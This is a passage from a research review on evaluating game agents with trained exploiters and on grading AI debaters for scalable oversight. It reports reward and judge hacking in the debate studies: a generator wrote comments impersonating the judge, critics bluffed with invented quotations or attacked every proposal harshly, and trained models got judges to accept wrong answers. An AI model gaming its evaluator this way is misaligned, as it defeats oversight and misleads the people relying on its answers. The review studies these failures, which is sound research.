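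Most of the new attacks were still ring attacks. They differed in the size of the ring, its position on the board or the stones inside it, and a human player would find all of them about equally easy to stop. The exception, the attacker in the first row, wins by reaching positions where KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for the moves the rule forbids.

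Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. Developers can therefore make a frozen exploiter harmless without making the agent much more robust. This is a reason to be careful about keeping old exploits as a permanent test, whether for Go programs or for language models that face adaptive attackers.

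### The highest-rated Pokémon agents

An agent with a high Elo rating can also lose to an opponent trained to beat it. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the official Pokémon tournament format, in which each player commands two creatures at a time and both players choose their moves simultaneously. Eleven agents played 100 games per pair, first with a single team and then with sets of 3, 10 and 30 teams.

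For each set, the researchers froze the agent with the highest Elo rating and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter started as a copy of an agent that imitates human players, because one starting from scratch might never win a game and so would have nothing to learn from. After three million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games in all four sets. The table compares this with how the other ten agents did against the same target in the three smaller sets.

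| Teams in the set | Target's Elo rating | Wins by the imitation agent | Wins by the most successful of the ten | Wins by the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,768 | 4% | 83% | About 100% |
| 3 | 1,736 | 5% | 41% | About 100% |
| 10 | 1,743 | 13% | 52% | About 100% |

With three teams, no agent in the panel beat the top agent even half the time, yet an opponent trained to win went from winning 5% of its games against that agent to winning nearly all of them. Part of the difference between these results may come from the scoring. The benchmark measures exploitability on the pairing of teams that most favors the exploiter, while results among the eleven agents are averaged over random pairings. With one team, the scoring doesn't differ in this way, and the panel did reveal a serious weakness. The highest-rated agent lost 83 of 100 games to an agent rated 51 points lower.

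The top one-team agent won all five of its matches against an intermediate human player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But strong players learned to beat it after enough games, as the exploiter had in three million steps.

### Does more self-play make an agent harder to exploit?

An opponent trained to win found something that a fixed panel missed in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game that Wall Street traders used to play with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player holds secret digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all the hands, and the others either bid higher or challenge. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play on small versions of the game.

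They then froze Solly at different points in its training and trained exploiters against each checkpoint for one million steps. In the three-player version, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly and could earn at most 2 units per round. It earned about 1.0 against a checkpoint with only 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later checkpoints. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so network size probably wasn't what limited it.

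In the two-player version, Solly won 19 units per 100 hands from GPT-4.1 and 9 from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It lost 4 per 100 hands to elite human players, but over so few hands that the result could easily be luck. It lost 12 per 100 hands to an exploiter, with a standard error of 3. The exploiter again found a weakness that the other opponents had not clearly shown, though this time it was modest.

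Solly had trained on billions of hands, while each exploiter trained for only a million steps with one fairly simple learning algorithm. Dewey and colleagues acknowledge that a better exploiter might win more. The decline from 1.0 to 0.25 shows that Solly became harder to beat for exploiters trained this way for a million steps. A method that searched more widely might not have produced the same decline.

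Results from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe, show how much the choice of exploiter matters. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), Anthony, Eccles and colleagues measured their agents in several ways during training. The agents' results kept improving against a fixed group of 15 strong agents, but against a fixed agent that imitates human play, they improved quickly and then levelled off.

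The researchers also built two kinds of exploiter, each playing alone against six copies of the target. Both sample possible orders for their units, predict how the other players will move, and choose the orders that lead to the best position. The stronger kind used the target's own network to judge positions and won up to 48% of games, whereas a player of equal strength would win about 14%. The weaker kind used networks other than the target's and had only a few samples of the target's moves. Its results got worse during training, while the stronger kind's hardly changed.

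The agents therefore became more robust against an opponent with little information about them, but stayed about as vulnerable as before to one with a lot. Reporting only one of these measurements would have been misleading about the effect of the training.

### When an exploiter fails

An exploiter that wins 90% of its games proves that the target has a weakness. If it wins 5%, the target may be robust, or the search may have been poor. The search was poor in one of Lisý and Bowling's tests, against a poker program that kept track of its exact cards but had learned to respond to only a few bet sizes. When they limited the exploiter to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a perfect exploiter using the same sizes would win 90. When they let the exploiter choose from 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

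Something similar happened in the nine-round Go experiment. The fifth, sixth and eighth defenders looked fairly robust because the attackers trained against them had won few games. The final attacker, which trained for longer, then beat all three, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders had been no more robust than the last defender, and that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

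A failed attack therefore supports a claim such as "this method, from this starting point and with this much computing, won 5% of games". A laboratory can make its results more informative by plotting the exploiter's win rate against its training budget. A target that is beaten after 10 GPU-days is easier to exploit than one that is beaten after 1,000, even if the exploiter ends up winning 90% of games against both. If the win rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure is probably too low.

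Tseng and colleagues drew such curves for the original KataGo and for the defender from the ninth round. At 256 search steps, a new attacker won over 60% of games against the defender after 500 GPU-days, sooner than Wang and colleagues' adversary had learned to beat the original KataGo. At higher search settings, the defender was harder to beat than the original. Reaching 1,024 steps took slightly more than four times the computing, and after 1,401 GPU-days the attacker had levelled off with a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 steps, whereas the original adversary had quickly gone on to beat KataGo at higher settings. Nine rounds of defense protected the defender when it searched deeply but apparently not when it didn't, a difference that no single win rate could have shown.

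If each of the many checkpoints on the curve plays only a few games, the top one will score highest partly by luck. Wang and colleagues played 50 games per checkpoint to trace their curves, then about 1,000 more with the strongest checkpoint. Repeating the whole training run is also important, because one run can get stuck where another would not.

The budget on such a curve measures the effort needed to discover an exploit. Using the exploit afterwards may take almost no effort, as the Go expert showed by learning the ring attack from game records. The method also assumes more access than ordinary games provide. Wang and colleagues' adversary could query KataGo's network freely, and local best response requires knowing how a program would act with every possible hand. An attacker without that access may need a bigger budget, unless an exploit developed against one system also works on another.

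### Why exploiters are a poor common yardstick

Exploits carry over to other agents, but usually in a much weaker form. The adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. It beat the vision-transformer program in 2.5% of games, while an attacker trained further against that program won 78%. A laboratory that had used the KataGo adversary as a standard opponent for all these programs would have concluded that KataGo was uniquely fragile.

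Even checkpoints of one program can differ in this way. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. An early attack on that older checkpoint didn't work well on the later versions.

To compare the worst cases of two agents, a laboratory therefore has to train a new exploiter for each. Yu and colleagues did this for three large games: no-limit hold'em, Battleship and Liar's Dice. Every exploiter had the same type of network as its target and trained for 10,000 updates, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but they don't bring every exploiter equally close to a true best response. Lisý and Bowling used an identical exploiter on all four poker programs, and changing when it could bet reversed the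 programs' ranking.

Yu and colleagues also had the agents play each other directly, with 1,024 games for each comparison. The ranking from these matches broadly agreed with the one from the exploiters, which makes it less likely that either ranking was an artifact of how the agents were evaluated. But in two of the three games, the difference between the best two training methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

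Exploiters can also become too strong to reveal differences between agents. In *VGC-Bench*, all four targets lost about 100% of their games, so the final win rates can't show which was the most robust. The number of training steps each exploiter needed to reach a win rate of, say, 90% might have shown this.

A fixed panel makes agents easy to compare, and each extra comparison requires only running the matches. But an agent's worst result against the panel covers only the opponents in it. If the agent will face people looking for its weaknesses, the laboratory also needs to know how much effort it takes to find one, and it can estimate that only by searching for one.

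## How have models trained to debate been graded?

Researchers have mostly graded debaters against one another, or against other checkpoints from the same training run. A judge decides who wins a debate, whereas the rules settle who wins at Go or poker, so a debater's rating depends on the judge as well as on its opponents. Many studies therefore also report judge accuracy, which requires an answer key and measures how often the judge picks the correct answer after two copies of the same model debate.

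### Ratings without training

In 2024, two groups used ratings to assess whether debate training looked worth trying. If judges are right more often when debaters are more persuasive, training models to win debates might make judges' verdicts more accurate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue for opposing answers to questions about science-fiction stories from a reading test called QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments. A program marked the quotations in those arguments that really came from the story. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument.

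The researchers made 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models without changing any weights. In one method, the debater drafts several versions of an argument and GPT-4-Turbo picks the most persuasive. In another, a model criticizes the draft and the debater revises it. Matching every debater against every other would take 190 pairings, so the researchers held a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar records, and each debater played four matches. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each debater in a match argued for both answers. The researchers anchored the Elo ratings by setting Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to zero.

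On a separate set of questions, higher debater ratings correlated strongly with more accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. Debaters did better when arguing the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating.

These ratings rank the 20 debaters but don't measure how any of them would do against a model trained to win. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates and also picked the debaters' most persuasive drafts. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same matches, each judge produced different ratings, and stronger judges spread the debaters over a wider range, so a 100-point lead reflects a different amount of skill under each judge. When humans judged, wrong verdicts in debate most often came from a weak argument by the debater with the correct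 answer, so even the best of these debaters would have been fairly easy reference opponents.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar method on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, higher-rated debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. On the other text questions, the debaters' ratings differed less, and so did the judges' accuracy with each debater. The researchers suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when only the debaters have the article.

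The ratings came from opening arguments alone, so they don't measure how well a debater answers an opponent. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that judges prefer text from their own family of models. Freezing the opponents would not remove such a bias, because a model from the judge's family would still have an advantage against all of them.

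### A debater and its own checkpoints

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported that training a debater had not made judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later trained another debater for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and first trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories. Whenever the side in training had to speak, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained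 on human verdicts, partly because the standard version agreed too readily with whoever was speaking.

To measure skill, the researchers held a round-robin tournament among checkpoints from the last round of training, including the model trained only by imitation. They converted each checkpoint's Elo rating into its chance of beating the average debater in the group, which was 31% for the imitation model and 67% for the final one. The final model beat the imitation model 82.5% of the time, very close to the 82% that the Elo formula gives from their ratings. This close fit is unsurprising because similar players from one run tend to rank consistently against each other.

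The 67% is an average over a pool of checkpoints, so it depends on which ones are included. The 82.5% was measured against one named opponent, but that opponent is the model's own starting point.

In a test on 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final model than with the imitation model. This is better evidence of useful improvement than either win rate, because accuracy is measured against the answer key. Arnesen and colleagues also replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. So the debaters had learned more than the quirks of one judge, although the researchers didn't similarly test them against outside opponents.

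The debaters may not have responded to each other much. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, as after two-turn debates, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict. If the debaters rarely engaged with each other, a match was close to a comparison of two separate essays, which would also help explain the orderly ranking. A cycle can arise only if an argument's success depends on what the opponent does. Debaters that learn to rebut could produce more cycles, and results against one set of opponents would then predict results against another less well.

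### Winning and being right

Several groups used Elo ratings in 2025 to study debaters without training their weights. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared a rating for winning with a rating for correctness. Their debaters were instructions to a single language model, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates". They started with 35 instructions in seven families, including logic, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they removed the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote new versions of the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

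The rating for winning is ordinary Elo. For correctness, two debaters form a team whose aim is to help the judge find the right answer. The team has a rating, T, each question has a difficulty rating, Q, and the formula is

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − T)/400))

The questions here serve as fixed opponents because they stay the same while the debaters change. But a researcher needs an answer key to calculate this rating.

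In one experiment, the ratings of debaters selected for winning had a correlation of 0.892 with judge accuracy on new questions. The experiment used only ten questions and the smallest of three models. The correlation also includes a family of "inept" debaters, which the researchers kept bad by removing its best performers. Very weak debaters have both low ratings and low accuracy, so including them can raise the correlation even if the ratings are a poor guide to which of the competent debaters is more truthful. In another run, the deception family overtook the logic family in the last two generations and finished with the highest average rating.

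The inept family was the closest thing to a reference opponent in this experiment, but its rating kept falling, so it was easier to beat in generation 20 than in generation 1. Reedi and colleagues also describe the logic family's rise to over 750 points as a 69% improvement in performance, but this percentage is meaningless because Elo has no natural zero.

Debaters can also be rated on questions with no correct answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a single judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When both sides spoke at the same time, OpenAI's o3 was rated highest at +111, Claude Sonnet 4 was second at +13, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. All four were rated higher when they defended the position they had favored before the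 debate.

The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and on average chose the same side in about 85% of them, whichever models were arguing. Each model argued both sides, so a judge that always chose the same side of a question would have given every model a win rate of 50%. A judge's preference for one side therefore makes debaters look more alike than they are. Without correct answers, Carro and colleagues couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy, so the ratings can't show whether o3 won because its positions were better supported or because it was better at persuading this judge.

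*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gave each model one rating as a debater and another as a judge. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable models had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. In this scheme the judge is the debaters' opponent. If both debaters become more persuasive, this helps both the one with the wrong answer and the one with the right answer, and the two effects can cancel out. Engels and colleagues expected debater ratings to stay flat for this kind of reason, and the result doesn't mean that stronger models are no better at debating.

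### Google DeepMind's debate training

In a DeepMind study published in August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a more capable debater and looked more closely at how its two roles developed. A single model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the generator, which solved mathematics problems, and the critic. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about two thirds of the problems when it attempted them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

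In debate, the generator and the critic split the reward according to the judge's votes. The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In one, the judge saw the solution without any criticism. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the answer key, which gives a rough idea of the best result a judge-based method could achieve.

| How the generator earned its reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
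|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Adding the critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the other two methods. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison with the answer key is also rough because it rests on one run.

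The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much of training. Without one, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write solutions with comments impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

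The researchers also tracked the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict matches the answer key and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than guesses. This is more informative than accuracy alone because, if 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

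The critic sometimes used methods the researchers did not want. It learned to point out steps the generator skipped, which often convinced the judge, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions included a directive to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but training produced the same behavior with or without it.

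The critic needed a word limit, because without one it had won almost every debate. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further the critic went over. Peak accuracy was similar under all three. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy held up. The limits also leave the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. If such a critic is kept as a reference opponent, its word limit is part of the opponent, and results against it at 100 words may not hold at 150.

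The judge's ability also affected the results. In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply to the critic made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level of ordinary debate with the standard judge. This extra round had not helped in early tests with the standard judge.

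### Why the win rate wasn't enough

The accuracy figures show how the generator developed, but they are little help in judging the critic. The self-play win rate doesn't solve this problem because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, it can stay stable while both players are still changing their strategies.

They therefore built a cross-play table from the checkpoints of the debate run with the 100-word limit. Each generator played the critic from the same point in training and the critics from 5% of training earlier and later. Each cell shows the generator's win rate, with one critic per row and one generator per column.

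Up to about 40% of the way through training, later generators did better against the same critic. To illustrate with invented numbers, a critic from the 20% mark might lose 50% of its debates against the generator from the 15% mark, 53% against the one from the 20% mark and 56% against the one from the 25% mark. For roughly the first 25% of training, later critics also did better against the same generator, so both players were improving.

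After those points, neither player improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. The generator's accuracy on new problems also levelled off at around 40%. This agreement is encouraging because the table doesn't use the answer key. A laboratory could build the same kind of table for a task without an answer key to estimate when the players have stopped improving. But the table alone wouldn't show whether a generator was winning more because its solutions were better or because it had become better at convincing the judge.

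The table covers only matches between near neighbors. If the researchers saved a checkpoint every 5% of training, including the start and the end, there would be 21 generators and 21 critics, and 441 possible pairings. The table would contain 61 of them. This leaves several possibilities untested:

- **Slow improvement.** Suppose that after the 40% mark, the generator's win rate against a fixed critic rose by one percentage point with every 5% of training. Noise could easily hide a change that small between neighbors. By the end of training it would add up to about 12 points, which a match between the final generator and the critic from the 40% mark could reveal.
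- **Forgetting.** The final generator might have lost the ability to withstand a type of criticism that was common early in training. It never met the early critics in these matches.
- **Slow cycles.** If a player's style takes a long time to come back to where it started, each checkpoint can still do better than the last against nearby opponents. Rising accuracy makes this an unlikely explanation of the generator's early progress, but the critic's progress has no comparable check.

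A complete table would help with all three, but every opponent in it would still come from one run. These opponents are even more closely related than usual because the generator and the critic are the same model with different instructions. If that model doesn't detect a certain kind of mathematical error, it may make the error as generator and miss it as critic at every checkpoint. Critics from the other debate runs would have been more independent, and critics from another company's model even more so.

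### Frozen players in the DeepMind experiments

Kenton and colleagues did use frozen players in two other experiments, but for training. In preliminary runs, they trained the generator against frozen critics, which were existing models accessed through an API. The results were no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. This fits the evidence from *SPIRAL* that a model can learn to exploit a static opponent. But Kenton and colleagues give no figures and don't name the critics, so the results could also be due to poor critics. A frozen critic that is unsuitable for training could still be useful for testing.

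The second experiment tested whether the critic could have done better in the main runs, where its reward had levelled off early. The researchers trained new critics on solutions from a frozen generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rewards that depended on the answer key. One critic was rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The other was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. So the model could learn to recognize wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn.

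Because the generator and the judge were both frozen, the second critic was nearly an exploiter, as defined in the previous section. If the researchers had rewarded it for winning whether or not the solution was correct, its score would have shown how badly a critic could beat that generator before that judge.

### No shared panel of debaters

Published work on debate does not seem to include a panel of frozen debaters that different research groups use as common opponents, though one may exist. However, Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues, and Reedi and colleagues all used QuALITY questions, as did Kenton, Siegel and colleagues for part of their study. Arnesen and colleagues also used debate transcripts from Khan and colleagues to train their model.

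The closest thing to a common test is a software package from Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. It compares debate with other ways of supervising a model by measuring how much each one rewards honesty. The score is the agent score difference:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge assigns to the incorrect answer when the model argues for that instead. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive score means the model does better by telling the truth. In a small trial with 100 grade-school mathematics questions, debate scored higher than the alternatives, including one in which the judge hears from only one side.

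This gives researchers a common formula and common code, but users choose their own debaters and judge. Two groups can both report a score of 0.29 even if their models had no opponents in common. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also grade the debate's rules more than the debaters. Some newer work has a similar focus. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weak judge give a stronger model more accurate rewards, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) proposes using several judges together.

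Ratings from different studies can't be compared without common opponents. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters relative to Claude 2.1, while Arnesen and colleagues rated theirs relative to the average of their own checkpoints. Both groups' debaters argued about the same kind of stories under similar rules, but the published ratings aren't enough to tell which group's best debater is stronger. The two would have to debate each other, or the same frozen opponents, before the same judge.

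## Does beating a reference debater mean giving truer answers?

A higher score against a reference debater does not by itself mean that a model's answers are truer, because the score depends on a judge that can be wrong. A win rate measures how a model does against one opponent, on one set of questions, before one judge. Freezing the opponent and the judge makes scores comparable over time, but a model can still raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors (judge hacking).

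### Two ways to raise the same score

Suppose a model proposes answers, a frozen critic attacks each one, and a frozen judge accepts or rejects it. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The proposer's win rate, w, is then

w = a × t + (1 − a) × f

The table shows two invented ways for w to rise from 60% to 70%.

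| | Answers correct (a) | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Win rate (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| After the model gets better at the task | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| After the model gets better at persuasion | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |

The critic, the judge and the questions are the same in all three rows. A developer who sees only the win rate can't distinguish the second row from the third.

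Something like the third row happens easily when there is no critic. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on grade-school mathematics, with a frozen judge as the only source of reward. In one case, the judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. With a weaker judge, acceptance reached nearly 100% and accuracy fell to 9%. Some accepted mistakes were very simple, such as a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

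Better judges were harder to fool, but a judge's size was a poor predictor of its quality. Wang trained the same small model against three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family. Late in training, the judges accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the model's wrong answers. So a debate score means little unless the developer names the judge as well as its size.

People can be persuaded too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate between language models about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, faulty logic or an early claim that anchors the reader. The other side's speeches stayed the same word for word, so the opponent was completely fixed. The rewriting moved verdicts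 by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong.

That figure has a wide margin of error, from 2.9 to 14.2 points. It may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none of them the other way. A live opponent might also have pointed out the trick.

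### A critic that wins by being harsh

Training a critic can move win rate and accuracy in opposite directions. In a 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own, researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, to debate itself about competition mathematics problems from the standard MATH dataset. One copy proposed a solution and the other criticized it. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model.

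The proposals became more accurate on problems held back from training, improving more than when the judge worked without a critic but less than when an answer key supplied the reward. But after the first 50 training steps of the longer game, the judge agreed with the answer key much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

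The proposer could keep improving because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution usually loses, but it still earns more on average than a wrong one. Suppose the proposer's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, while the judge's acceptance rate falls from 90% to 40% for correct solutions and from 30% to 10% for wrong ones. The proposer's win rate then drops from 78% to 37%, even though more of its answers are correct.

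A developer could avoid this misreading by testing the proposer against a critic frozen early in training. A critic frozen late in training would be a poor reference opponent before this judge because it wins mostly through its tone. A proposer that learned to beat it might only have learned to sound more confident.

The accuracy comparison uses one random seed, and the researchers spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and they suspect this is why the researchers restricted the length of its reasoning. When Qwen was the judge, all the training methods gave similar accuracy. The harsh criticism still appeared, but more slowly.

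### Choosing the best of many critiques

If a trained critic can mislead the judge, a developer might prefer a fixed one that only follows a prompt. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared the two options in 2026 using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and submits the one with the highest score. This method doesn't change any model's weights, but raising N selects more strongly for a high score, somewhat as longer training does. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The procedure determines the critic's choice first, then the proposer's.

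1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads every solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the score it could expect if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one. With m = 1, this is the plain average over all 50.
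4. They calculate how often the proposer would submit each solution if it drew n of them at random and chose the one with the highest score from step 3.
5. The proposer's accuracy is the probability that the submitted solution is correct according to the answer key.

Step 4 needs no further sampling. If the 50 solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), the chance of submitting the one with rank r is (r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n. The chance of submitting the top solution is 2% when n is 1 and about 18% when n is 10. Because n and m are separate, the researchers could strengthen the proposer without changing the critic.

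A stronger critic could help in principle. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after three different critiques. It gives a wrong solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because only the third critique exposes the mistake. The wrong solution has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60, but the correct solution leads by 0.5 to 0.1 when each is scored after its most damaging critique.

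In the experiment, selecting solutions to ten programming problems by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a prompted critic with m = 1 made accuracy rise instead as selection got stricter. Strengthening the critic by raising m to 10 had no measurable further effect on programming, formal proofs or visual puzzles.

A follow-up analysis suggests that the fixed critic did well because the procedure averaged over many of its critiques. Averaging improved accuracy a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. A developer who uses a fixed critic as a reference opponent should therefore collect many critiques of each answer, though this gets expensive. With replies included, the full procedure took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost roughly $500 per question.

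One of the group's examples shows that a critique can persuade the judge of the right verdict with a false argument. The problem was to find the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer's formula was wrong. For three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle, it gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other end. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge put the solution's chance of being correct at 59%. A stronger critique incorrectly gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

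The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so a small benefit from a stronger critic could have gone unnoticed. The judge usually answered in a single word, and the debaters had no private reasoning. The method also leaves out learning from one question to the next, which matters a lot in real training.

This last limit may explain why Kenton and colleagues found that training with frozen critics worked no better than training without a critic. In best-of-N selection, the proposer only chooses among solutions it would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, the proposer can learn what a particular frozen critic misses and exploit it on every later question. The two studies also used different models, tasks and judges, so this is only one possible explanation.

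### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests a way to check whether a critic is useful before relying on it. The researchers tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and wrong answers equally. It had no effect in the other two.

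In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairs, where the judges tended to summarize what the critic had said. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of these judges, it had done its own checking in 82% of them without a critic but only 31% with one. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and each met both conditions or neither. It also measured verdicts without training on them. But both conditions are easy to test on questions with known answers, and if a critic fails them, beating it is weak evidence of accuracy.

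Replacing the judge can reverse the effect of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
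| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. By design, about half of the people started with a mistaken belief about the topic, so they had more to gain. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already. Still, every judge had the same debaters and questions, and reading the debates made one judge significantly more accurate and another much less so.

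When small groups of human judges voted after a debate, with more weight for confident voters, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of three or seven model judges showed no significant gain from voting. Those panels consisted of copies of one model, so the judges probably made many of the same errors.

### Frozen judges and trained judges

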